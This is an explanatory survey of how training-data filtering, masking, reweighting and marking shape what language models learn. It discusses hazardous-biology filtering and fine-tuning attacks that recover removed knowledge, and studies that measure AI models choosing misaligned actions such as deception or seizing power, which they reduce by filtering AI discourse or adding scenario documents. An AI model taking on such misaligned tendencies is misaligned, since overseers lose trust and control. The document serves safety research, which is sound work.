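# Documents, spans and tokens as units for changing what language models learn from training data

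## Where training on a text can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train it to predict the next token across an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the web. These collections include material that developers do not want a model to reproduce, and some that they would prefer it never learned, such as abuse, private addresses and instructions for making weapons. Developers can train the finished model to refuse. They can also act earlier, by changing the training text or the way the model trains on it. Rathi and Radford (2026) report in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that most leading laboratories already do some basic filtering for safety.

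Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, note that models trained on toxicity-filtered text come out somewhat less toxic but also worse at detecting toxicity. This drawback has encouraged researchers to try milder operations, such as leaving a passage in view without training the model to write it, putting a warning mark in front of it, or adding a comment after it. All of these require deciding how much text to change, as ordinary filtering already does. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filters that "detect, remove, or redact content", including sexual material and personal identifiers. Redacting only a phone number keeps the rest of the page, which would be lost if the whole page were removed.

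### Next-token training

Training runs in stages. In pretraining, by far the longest, the model learns to predict the text in the main collection; Dolma, an open English-language corpus, holds three trillion tokens. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide it into instruction tuning, which uses requests paired with good responses, and preference alignment, which uses pairs of responses where people accepted one and rejected the other. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training called midtraining, a term with no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between the other two, typically with more specialised data (code, mathematics, text in the form of instructions) mixed into general text, and with less data than pretraining but more than post-training.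 Researchers who cannot afford to pretrain from scratch often continue pretraining an existing model on altered text.

Pretraining, midtraining and instruction tuning all use the cross-entropy loss to measure error. At each position, the model receives the true text so far and assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.61, and a probability of 1 gives 0. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the average loss over a batch of tokens. The model always predicts from the true text and not from its own earlier guesses, a practice known as teacher forcing, so its input includes even passages that it would never have produced.

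For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, with a weight wᵢ on each position, the loss is:

L = Σᵢ wᵢ · [ −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

Here p is the probability that the model gives to token xᵢ after the tokens before it. In ordinary training every weight is 1.

### The two roles of a token

In a 1,000-token article, the token at position 401 is the one being predicted in only the 401st term of the sum, and it is part of the preceding text in each of the 599 terms that follow. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, call these the target role and the context role. The model learns to predict a token through its target role and learns to use it in predicting later tokens through its context role.

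The weight wᵢ acts on the target role alone. Set w₄₀₁ to zero and the model gets no training signal for predicting that token, yet it still reads the token 599 times. Yuan and colleagues make the separation explicit by writing the loss with two copies of the text, a context copy c and a target copy y:

L = Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | c₁ … cᵢ₋₁)

Ordinary training uses the same text as both the target y, which the model learns to predict, and the context c, which it reads when predicting later tokens. Changing only y alters what the model learns to predict at one position, while changing only c alters what it reads from that position on. The two roles need to be considered separately because, in experiments, a wrong token that did less damage as a target could do more damage as context.

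Post-training already trains on some parts of a text and not others. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) trains models on text with safety labels written into it. During instruction tuning, it gives the user's prompt zero weight in the loss and the response full weight, so the model learns to answer requests without learning to write them.

### Label unit, action unit and action

An intervention on unwanted text involves three separate decisions. The first is the label unit, the stretch of text that a classifier or rule scores as a whole. It may be a document, a single token, or a span (a run of tokens inside a document, such as a sentence or a line). The second is the action unit, the stretch the intervention applies to. The third is the action, which may be to remove, mask, replace, reweight, penalise, mark or insert text.

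The unit of text that is labeled can differ from the unit at which training is changed. In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) run a toxicity classifier over sentences, give every token its sentence's label, and then change the loss token by token. A harmless word in a toxic sentence is therefore labeled toxic. Readers can't infer from the term "token-level loss" how finely the text was judged.

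In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) scored segments of text (sentences of prose or lines of code) and used the scores in several ways. In some runs, they averaged the scores over each document and dropped documents whose average fell below a threshold. In others, they put a "good" or "bad" control token before each segment, scaled each segment's loss by a factor that depended on its score, or trained the model to assign lower probability to every token in low-scoring segments.

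A classifier can learn from labels on one unit of text and then label another, so a developer who has labels only for whole sentences or documents can still filter individual tokens. Rathi and Radford trained some of their token classifiers this way. A language model labeled whole sentences or documents, and each token took the label of the text around it.

### One article, eight things to do to it

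To compare the actions, suppose a 1,000-token article tells the history of a chemical plant. Tokens 401 to 440 contain a hazardous instruction, and the other 960 are benign. Suppose also, for now, that the developer knows exactly which tokens are hazardous.

The bluntest option is to drop the whole article, which removes all 40 hazardous targets but also 960 benign ones. This is equivalent to setting the weight in the formula to zero at every position, because the text of a document affects training only through the weighted predictions that depend on it. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats selection as a special case of reweighting. A developer can fill the gap with other text. Korbak and colleagues kept the total number of training tokens fixed by going through the surviving documents several times, though repetition does not restore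 information that only the dropped article contained.

Token removal is narrower. In Rathi and Radford's version, a placeholder replaces each hazardous token and those positions get zero weight. The model neither reads nor predicts the instruction, and it still trains on all 960 benign targets. However, the text can lose coherence, because the 560 tokens after the gap may refer to something that was removed.

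Loss masking sets the loss weights of the 40 tokens to zero and leaves the text unchanged. The article stays coherent and the model isn't trained to write the instruction, but it still reads all 40 tokens when it predicts the text that follows them. Rathi and Radford consider this a possible leak, because the model may form useful internal representations of the masked material. Wang and colleagues mask toxic text to get such representations, so that the model can recognise toxicity. Keeping masked text as context suits a developer who wants to suppress only a way of speaking, but not one who wants to suppress knowledge.

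Reweighting uses values between these extremes, or above 1 for text that should count more. Korbak and colleagues multiply a segment's loss by exp(R/β), where R is the segment's score (for toxicity, the negative of the probability that it is toxic) and β is a constant. With β at 0.4, a segment scoring −0.92 gets a weight of about 0.1, and a segment scoring 0 keeps its full weight. At a weight of 0.1, the 40 hazardous targets give as much signal as four ordinary ones. If the whole article gets that weight, the benign text loses the equivalent of 864 targets. Repeating a document has a similar effect to raising its weight.

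Penalising a token changes the form of its loss term as well as its size. For a hazardous token, the unlikelihood loss is −log(1 − p), which grows with the token's probability p under the model. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.01 at a probability of 0.01, so the penalty becomes small once the token is unlikely. A negative weight on the ordinary loss would also push the probability down, but that loss has no lower bound and would keep falling as the probability fell. As with a mask, the 40 tokens stay visible to the model.

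The remaining actions change the text. *Replacing* means putting new text in the same place, which changes both roles together. In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), a language model rewrites harmful text as an explanation of its risks, aiming to make every sentence safe when read alone. If a developer replaced only the 40-token passage with a 60-token version, the model would train on 60 new targets and none of the old hazardous ones.

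*Marking* keeps every original prediction target but changes the context in which the model learns it. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) put a special token right before each hazardous sentence and exclude that token from the loss, so the model never learns to produce it. They hope the model will associate the hazardous content with the token and withhold that content when the token is absent. Yuan and colleagues mark single tokens by adding a learned signal to their input representations. Since the model predicts a token before reading it, this signal affects only the token's role as context for later predictions.

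*Inserting* adds ordinary text, which the model learns to write. *Beyond Safe Data* appends a short label to every segment, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds a reflection to each document that scores 3 or more on a harm scale from 0 to 5, and to an equal quantity of benign text. These reflections average 53 tokens and increase the size of the training mix by 0.55%. One of them would lengthen the chemical-plant article by about 5%. Because the model predicts text from left to right, an insertion affects only the text after it, so it must come before a passage to change how the model predicts that passage.

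| Action on the example article | Benign targets lost (of 960) | Hazardous targets kept (of 40) | Hazardous tokens still read (of 40) | Text added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40 | 40 | none |
| Remove the document | 960 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Remove the 40 tokens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 placeholders |
| Mask the 40 tokens | 0 | 0 | 40 | none |
| Replace the passage | 0 | 0 | 0 | the rewrite |
| Reweight the passage to 0.1 | 0 | 40, worth 4 | 40 | none |
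| Penalise the 40 tokens | 0 | 0 (40 penalised) | 40 | none |
| Mark the passage | 0 | 40 | 40 | 1 special token |
| Insert a reflection afterwards | 0 | 40 | 40 | about 53 tokens |

The zeros in the column for benign losses depend on labels that fit the passage exactly. If the passage starts in the middle of one sentence and ends in the middle of the next, and the two sentences total 70 tokens, a mask based on sentence labels also removes 30 benign targets. Token counts are also only a rough guide to what a model learns. Rathi and Radford point out that some text improves a model's ability in a subject without containing any knowledge of it, and a classifier that detects such knowledge will not flag that text.

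### Thresholds, precision and recall

Real labels come from classifiers that make mistakes. A classifier gives each unit a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold above which a unit counts as hazardous. Two quantities describe the result. Precision is the share of flagged units that really are hazardous, and recall is the share of hazardous units that the classifier flags:

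precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives)

recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives)

A false positive is a flagged benign unit, and a false negative is an unflagged hazardous one. Lowering the threshold never lowers recall, but it usually lowers precision. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R) as 2PR/(P + R), an average that falls closer to the lower of the two. Accuracy is of little use when the target is rare. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, an appendix to Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, gives the example of a million tweets, 100 of them relevant, where a classifier that flags nothing is right 99.99% of the time. The same classifier would be right on about 96% of the tokens in the chemical-plant article.

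Rathi and Radford choose the threshold with the highest F1 by default, and a lower one when they are willing to lose more benign text to increase recall. F1 weights precision and recall equally, which is questionable when missing a weapons recipe matters more than losing a paragraph of history. False positives also affect some groups more than others. Jurafsky and Martin note that toxicity classifiers wrongly flag harmless text by speakers of minority dialects such as African American English.

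A threshold for whole documents is particularly hard to set when hazardous passages are short. Suppose that, in a set of 100 articles of 1,000 tokens each, ten articles each contain one 40-token hazardous passage. Then 400 tokens are hazardous and 99,600 are benign. These figures and those below are invented, but the arithmetic holds generally. Precision and recall are counted in tokens throughout.

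| Filter | Tokens removed | Hazardous tokens caught | Recall | Precision | Benign tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents, high threshold: 5 flagged, 4 of them hazardous | 5,000 | 160 | 40% | 3.2% | 4,840 |
| Documents, low threshold: 30 flagged, including all 10 hazardous | 30,000 | 400 | 100% | 1.3% | 29,600 |
| Documents, perfect classifier: exactly the 10 flagged | 10,000 | 400 | 100% | 4% | 9,600 |
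| Tokens, imperfect classifier: 500 flagged, 360 of them hazardous | 500 | 360 | 90% | 72% | 140 |

A perfect document classifier has an F1 of 1 when scored by document, but its precision cannot exceed 4% when scored by amount of text, because 96% of every article it correctly removes is benign. Scores from classifiers that label different units are therefore comparable only after conversion to the same unit.

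An imperfect document classifier can miss a short hazardous passage in a long text because the passage barely changes the text's score. Suppose a 1,000-token article has 25 sentences, and one 40-token sentence scores 0.95 for hazard while the rest score 0.01. The article's average is about 0.048. A harmless article whose sentences all score 0.05 ranks above it, so any threshold on the average that catches the hazardous article also discards the harmless one. Scoring each article by its worst sentence would rank the hazardous article higher, but removing it would still discard 960 benign tokens along with the 40 hazardous ones.

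How much finer labels help depends on how hazardous text is distributed. If the passage filled 800 of the 1,000 tokens, perfect document labels would reach 80% precision, and finer labels could spare only the other 200 tokens. Rathi and Radford think short passages matter because models can pick up abilities from brief runs of text in otherwise unrelated documents. An early model, for example, acquired some French from phrases scattered through English pages. Their experiments on medical text also favour token labels. However, finer labels are harder to get right, since whether "virus" belongs to virology or to computer security depends on the words on both sides of it. They also take more computation, and Xu and colleagues observe that at the scale of pretraining most data-weighting methods assign one weight to a whole source or cluster of documents.

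The right threshold also depends on what is done to the flagged text. If a benign token is masked from the loss, the model doesn't learn to predict it, but the token still serves as context. With an unlikelihood loss, the model learns to avoid the token. Lee and colleagues describe the errors that occur when sentences are marked with a special token. A low threshold marks benign sentences, so refusal spreads to them, and a high threshold leaves hazardous sentences unmarked.

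## Removing whole documents about weapons and about misaligned AI

When a developer drops a document, the model neither predicts its tokens nor sees them as context, including those in harmless sentences. But the developer has to make only one decision per document, and no masked or marked copy remains for the model to learn from. Researchers have measured this tradeoff by pretraining models from scratch on filtered data, first removing documents about weapons and then documents about AI systems that misbehave.

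### A filter for hazardous biology

Anyone who downloads a model's weights (its learned parameters) can train it further, and the developer cannot take the copies back. Safeguards added in post-training typically fail within a few hundred steps of such training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without any hazardous biology data would withstand more of this further training.

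They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining, then on 50 billion tokens in a midtraining stage richer in scientific papers. Real weapons knowledge would be risky to work with, so they used WMDP-Bio as a stand-in. It is a public multiple-choice test on subjects such as dual-use virology, and it comes with 24,453 related research papers.

Their filter starts with a blocklist. A language model extracted technical terms from 15,231 of the papers, and a second pass kept only terms relevant to biological risk. The researchers also required that hazardous papers account for at least 40% of a term's occurrences in their labelled biology papers. This left 6,178 terms. The filter flagged any document with two or more of them as suspicious, which was 8.42% of the 410 million pretraining documents and 9.36% of the midtraining documents.

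A small classifier can then review the suspicious documents. It reads a long document in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold, so the label unit is smaller than the action unit. The threshold was 0.0105, so the classifier had to give a chunk only about a 1% probability of being hazardous for the filter to remove the document. Even with both steps running on all the data, filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

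O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions of the filter. The strong filter removed every suspicious document in both stages. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in midtraining it kept suspicious documents that the classifier cleared, so it removed only 4.96% of midtraining documents. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models trained on some of the remaining text more than once.

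### What the filtered models knew

Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, against 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other language models could all answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that presents each option separately and takes the one the model gives the highest probability as its answer. The general score in the table averages four benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and reading.

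| Filter | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as chance when the options were hidden, but kept half or slightly more of the unfiltered model's margin over chance when the options were shown. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that models learn general tricks for multiple-choice questions, which could account for some of the remaining margin.

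They then attacked the models by training them on the hazardous papers for 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by circuit breaking, the best post-training method, which scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking wore off even when models were trained further on ordinary Wikipedia articles, but the same training did not change the filtered models' scores on hazardous knowledge.

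O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can easily run thousands more. They expect finding good data to be harder, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. That argument is stronger for unpublished know-how than for published science, and the papers used in the attack came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research.

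The protection failed when the knowledge was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous papers and asked them with and without the abstract in view. Filtered models did well when they were given the abstract. The filter had removed particular facts, but the models still learned to read technical biology from the rest of the collection. A model with a search tool could therefore recover much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking impaired the models' ability to use information in the prompt, and combining it with filtering gave better protection overall. No combination withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

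O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could take advantage of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only.

### Scoring documents about weapons at Anthropic

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic widened the target to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They scored every document for harmfulness and removed those that scored above a threshold. Like O'Brien and colleagues, they kept the number of training examples fixed, but they replaced the removed documents with new text from a larger initial pool, whereas O'Brien and colleagues repeated text.

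Chen and colleagues put much of their work into choosing the scorer. The cheapest candidate to run measured how densely a document mentioned items on a list of dangerous names. Another rated a document as probably harmful if a language model specialised in harmful documents predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. The most accurate was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted with a written description of forbidden content. It reached an F1 of 0.96 but was too expensive to run on a whole pretraining collection, so they used a much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, which reached 0.94.

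These F1 scores were a poor guide to how well the filter would work. Chen and colleagues had no labelled web documents, so they measured F1 on synthetic documents, which were a language model's answers to hazardous questions and to ordinary science questions. When they added the large model as a second check on the small model's decisions, the filter stopped working, and a model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on hazardous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real web pages differ too much from the synthetic documents. A classifier therefore needs testing on the kind of text it will filter, and preferably by training a model on what it lets through.

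With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, each with an uncertainty of 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33% reduction because they count only the margin over random guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

By the same measure, O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed 42% of the margin when the answer options were shown, and their weak filter removed 50%. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but the two results are closer than they look from the raw scores. The Anthropic model also had little hazardous knowledge to lose, and Chen and colleagues left testing its resistance to further training for later work.

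As the researchers made the filter more aggressive, performance in ordinary chemistry and biology fell first. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant loss in those sciences, general knowledge, code or prose. The mathematics results were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

### Removing and adding documents about AI

O'Brien and colleagues think filtering works on facts about viruses because those facts come from a fairly small set of documents. They doubt that it works on propensities, meaning tendencies to behave in a certain way. They tested a model from *Safety Pretraining* whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text. Examples in the prompt led it into harmful answers more easily than they did its unfiltered counterpart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly says that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of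 knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered training data to target a propensity directly. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them might learn to expect such behaviour from an AI, and then produce it when asked to act as one. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, and tested it on 6.9-billion-parameter models with much the same training set-up as *Deep Ignorance*.

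Their filter uses only keywords. It removes any document that contains a term such as "Skynet", "OpenAI" or "large language model". It also removes any document that contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "dangerous". The filter flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced by resampling the remaining documents.

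They also tried adding documents. They used language models to write thousands of articles, stories and lecture transcripts for each of 2,671 scenarios in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. One set of documents shows the AI behaving well, often after considering the bad option, and another shows it behaving badly. They trained a separate model with each set, which made up about 1% of that model's training tokens.

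To measure misalignment, Tice and colleagues gave the models scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned action and recorded how often each model chose the misaligned one. The "held-out" scenarios in the table come from a textbook and had no matching synthetic documents. The other three columns use the 2,671 scenarios that had matching documents. In the last column, the models also received an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

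| Training text | Before post-training, held-out | Before post-training | After, no instruction | After, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 39.6% | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| AI discourse removed | 21.7% | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Misaligned examples added | 40.1% | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
| Aligned examples added | 5.9% | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| AI discourse removed, aligned examples added | 4.0% | 4.2% | 15.6% | 7.3% |

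Removing AI discourse reduced misaligned choices, which counts against a strict rule that filtering affects only knowledge. It lowered the rate of these choices by 14 points before post-training and by 4 to 6 points after. Adding aligned examples lowered the rate more, by 35 points before post-training and 22 to 24 after. Combining filtering with these examples lowered it slightly further, but post-training mostly erased that extra gain.

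Each question has only two options, so random choice would give 50%. The unfiltered model's 44.7% before post-training is close to that, so it is weak evidence of a settled tendency to misbehave. The filtered model may have learned little about how an AI behaves. On a separate personality test, it scored higher than the unfiltered model on traits such as narcissism, which Tice and colleagues attribute to its answers being closer to chance.

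### Added documents as a change of weight

Adding documents is the same kind of operation as filtering them out, except that it raises their weight instead of setting it to zero. Tice and colleagues call it upsampling, though that word usually means repeating documents already in the collection. They wrote new documents because natural examples of well-behaved AI were rare, and this raised such documents from almost nothing to about 1% of the total. The 5 billion added pretraining tokens reduced every other document's share by about 1%, whereas the filter removed more than 9% of the data.

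Weight is only part of the explanation, because weighting data more heavily can't add content it lacks. In another experiment, Tice and colleagues added 881 million tokens of public-domain fiction rewritten to include kind AI characters, such as a steadfast AI companion for Huckleberry Finn. This had much less effect than 500 million tokens of the scenario documents. They suspect that most words in a novel describe plot and scenery, and that good behaviour in a low-stakes story transfers poorly to high-stakes choices. The scenario documents also closely resemble the test, including the held-out questions, which share its format and many of its themes.

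Adding documents is less effective at suppressing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with false information and mixed the rewritten versions into the midtraining data. They found no convincing improvement over filtering alone, and the false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology. They suspect that even false text about biology helped the models guess.

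When the documents are added also matters. Tice and colleagues put 500 million tokens of aligned examples into the last billion tokens of training, about a tenth of what they used when adding examples throughout. Before post-training, that model chose the misaligned action only 0.9% of the time. After post-training without the instruction, it did so 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% for the model that had seen aligned examples from the start. A developer could therefore train an existing model on such documents, while removing documents requires pretraining again.

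Surprisingly, a model given misaligned examples throughout training was less misaligned after post-training than the unfiltered model, at 20.9% against 33.5% with the instruction. When the examples were added only at the end of training, the rate was 42.6%. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model exposed to bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it later. The weaker recognition of toxicity in models trained on filtered text suggests the same idea. When the researchers trained the models further on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, all of them became broadly misaligned, including the one trained on aligned examples.

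### How much the filters removed by mistake

Both blocklists favour recall and remove a lot of harmless text. Tice and colleagues built theirs to catch all 230 misalignment documents in a labelled set of 529 while flagging less than 10% of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues measured 98% recall for theirs, but its precision was 58% on scientific text and 44% once they included web documents.

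Precision on the real collection was probably even lower. With the classifier's threshold raised to 0.5, the two-step filter removes 0.94% of pretraining documents, while the blocklist alone removes 8.42%. If the classifier's scores are accurate, nearly nine in ten of the documents the blocklist removed, about 31 million, were more likely harmless than hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with the 0.5 threshold but left it out of their main tests, so it isn't clear how much of the over-removal they needed.

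Matching keywords anywhere in a document contributes to the problem. "Robot" in one paragraph and "dangerous" in another are enough to trigger the filter of Tice and colleagues, and a long document is more likely to contain such a pair. The filter removed a podcast transcript in which an advertisement for a course on professional networking is followed by a remark that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any equally intelligent species. The weak filter for biology, even with its classifier, removed a report on oil prices during the Covid-19 pandemic and an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament.

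Removing whole documents had little effect on general ability in the reported scores. The strong biology filter lowered the average of four benchmarks by half a point. The weak filter raised it by 1.8 points, almost entirely because of one reading test whose scores varied widely between runs; without that test, its average is within 0.2 points of the unfiltered model's. Removing AI discourse lowered the average of seven benchmarks from 0.49 to 0.48. Adding aligned examples throughout training lowered it further, to 0.45, and the score on a set of school science questions dropped from 0.85 to 0.74. Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of these differences are probably due to chance.

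The scores are less reassuring about knowledge close to what the filters removed. The strong filter lowered the score on MMLU, a test of 57 subjects, four of them biological, by 1.7 points. If every subject counted equally and the whole loss fell on those four, each would have dropped by about 24 points. Nothing shows that this happened, but an average over 57 subjects could hide it. O'Brien and colleagues claim no net loss only for abilities outside biology, and Chen and colleagues saw performance in chemistry and biology decline first. Filtering single tokens instead of whole documents is an attempt to spare this neighbouring knowledge, and Rathi and Radford compare the two methods directly.

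Replacing the removed text also helps keep scores up. A developer with spare web pages can use them to replace the 9% that was removed, but scientific papers are scarcer. When the weak filter removed documents from midtraining, O'Brien and colleagues replaced them with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had passed, so that the share of science stayed similar. Their results therefore show how filtering affects scores when good substitutes are available.

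### Filters in released models

Developers who filter their training data rarely explain how. In the model card for its 2025 open-weight models, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge" (quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025). O'Brien and colleagues list several such statements from leading developers. None gives precise details of what the developer removed, how much, or how it checked the result. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep quiet for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

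Reflection AI released the open-weight model Beam in November 2026. The company trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, 43 times as many as O'Brien and colleagues used, and tested the finished model for help with biological and chemical weapons. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes pretraining filters for personal data and sexual material, and the company leaves filters tailored to other harms to future work. Tice and colleagues advise against using their blocklist in production and recommend classifiers that make fewer mistakes.

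## Marking, filtering or reweighting sentences by a preference score

Dropping documents from the training data also removes whatever the model could have learned from them. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2023 that unwanted text should stay in the data, as long as training steers the model away from imitating it. They compared document filtering with four methods that keep every sentence. The best-performing method put a "good" or "bad" token before each sentence, and much later work on marking text derives from it.

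### Scores for sentences and lines

The experiments cover three tasks, each with an automatic scorer in place of human preferences. For toxicity, the score was based on a probability from a classifier called Detoxify. Korbak and colleagues scored sentences because Detoxify had learned from short online comments and might not work on long documents. For personal information, the program Scrubadub counted items such as email addresses, phone numbers and names, and the score was the negative of the count per character. Scrubadub also counts places and organisations, so a sentence about the history of Paris is scored as if it leaked personal information. For code, a style checker counted violations of PEP 8, the Python style guide, per character of each line. Whether a line breaks the guide can depend on the lines above it, so lines are not fully self-contained units.

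All the models had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The tokens came from 1.95 million documents in the Pile, an open text collection, for the first two tasks and from 1.5 million Python files for the third. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were about 55 times as large and trained on about 166 times as many tokens.

### The five objectives

Below, R is a segment's score, p is the probability the model assigns, and t is a threshold. Each formula gives the loss for one document.

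Filtering keeps or drops a whole document by its average score:

L = −log p(document) if average R > t, otherwise 0

Conditional training is ordinary training on the marked text, with a control token c before each segment s:

L = −log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …)

The model learns to predict the control tokens, unlike the hazard marks of 2026 described earlier. Previous researchers had usually put such tokens before whole documents. Korbak and colleagues found that marking segments worked "substantially better", but they give no figures. This is the paper's only comparison of two units for the same action.

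Unlikelihood training uses the ordinary loss on segments above the threshold and the unlikelihood loss, scaled by a constant α, on every token x of the others:

L = −Σ (segments above t) log p(s) − α Σ (tokens in other segments) log(1 − p(x))

Reward-weighted regression (RWR) has no threshold, only the exponential weight described earlier:

L = −Σ (segments) exp(R/β) · log p(s)

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) computes a separate weight for each token. The model gets an extra output V, which estimates at each token what the segment's score will be. The weight depends on how far the actual score differs from that estimate, and a second term trains the estimate itself:

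L = −α Σ (tokens) exp((R − V)/β) · log p(x) + (1 − α) Σ (tokens) (V − R)²

Only AWR produces different weights for tokens in the same segment, and even there the score R belongs to the segment.

### One insult through all five

Suppose a forum page has 25 sentences of 20 tokens each. One is an insult that Detoxify scores at 0.30 for toxicity, and the other 24 are harmless and score 0.0006 each. The example uses Korbak and colleagues' settings for toxicity, with a threshold of 0.00056 for conditional training and 0.00078 for filtering and unlikelihood, and β set to 1 for both kinds of regression.

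| Method | Unit scored | Unit acted on | Effect on the insult | Effect on the other 24 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | document, by averaging sentences | document | dropped | dropped |
| Conditional training | sentence | sentence | marked "bad" | marked "bad" |
| Unlikelihood | sentence | token | all 20 tokens penalised | ordinary training |
| RWR | sentence | sentence | weight 0.74 | weight 0.999 |
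| AWR | sentence | token | weights from about 0.8 to 1.05 | weights near 1 |

The page's average toxicity is 0.0126, about 16 times the filtering threshold. A single sentence rated above 0.005 would have been enough to get the page dropped.

Conditional training marks the harmless sentences "bad" too, because their score of 0.0006 is just over its threshold. The model still trains on them, which limits the effect. Unlikelihood training does not penalize the harmless sentences, but for a token in the insult that the model gives a probability of 0.2, it replaces the ordinary loss of 1.61 with a penalty of 0.22.

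RWR has little effect on the insult, which keeps 74% of its weight. With β at 1, even a sentence that is certainly toxic keeps 37%. For personal information and code, β was 10, and the scores are tiny because they are counts per character. A 100-character sentence with two phone numbers scores −0.02 and gets a weight of 0.998, so for that task RWR was almost the same as ordinary training.

The weights for AWR depend on the value estimate. Suppose the estimate is −0.10 early in an insult and the sentence's actual score is 0.20 lower, which gives a weight of 0.82. By the end of the sentence, after the abusive words, the estimate has fallen to −0.35, which is below the actual score, so the weight rises to 1.05. AWR therefore reduces the weight of tokens only where the sentence scores worse than the estimate. Once the estimate reflects the insult, the remaining tokens count in full or slightly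 more, which seems the wrong way round for a method meant to discourage insults.

### Unwanted output against ability

Korbak and colleagues measured unwanted output by having each model write 4,096 short texts without a prompt, then scoring them with the same scorers that had labelled the training data. Reusing the scorers is a weakness, because a model that had learned to write toxic text that Detoxify misses would do as well as one that had learned to avoid toxic text.

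They measured general ability partly by closeness to GPT-3, a much larger model. They drew 4,096 texts from GPT-3 and calculated how much less probable each small model found them, on average, than GPT-3 did:

KL ≈ average of log( p_GPT-3(text) / p(text) )

A lower value suggests a more capable model, though the measure favours ordinary training because GPT-3 was trained that way. Codex, a related model for programming, replaced GPT-3 for code.

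Conditional training did best overall. On toxicity, it lowered the average score of the model's output from 0.0141 to 0.0011 and stayed closest to GPT-3 of the five methods. On the other two tasks, no method beat it on both reducing unwanted output and staying close to the reference model. Filtering reduced unwanted output the most on code style and ranked first or second on the other tasks, but its models drifted furthest from the reference model on personal information and code. Unlikelihood worked well on toxicity but achieved little on the other two tasks. RWR and AWR reduced unwanted output only slightly, and the models trained with them still lost ability.

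The researchers also trained each finished model further on eight language-understanding tasks from the GLUE benchmark. The table gives average test scores. A network with no pretraining scored 53.4.

| Pretraining method | Toxicity models | Personal-information models |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 |
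| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 |

The very low score for RWR on toxicity probably has more to do with the training settings than with the weights, which were close to 1 for most sentences. The RWR and AWR toxicity runs used batches 16 times as large as the others, which meant a sixteenth as many model updates for the same number of tokens. This difference arose because Korbak and colleagues tuned batch size separately for each method, but it makes the two regression methods a poor test of reweighting in general.

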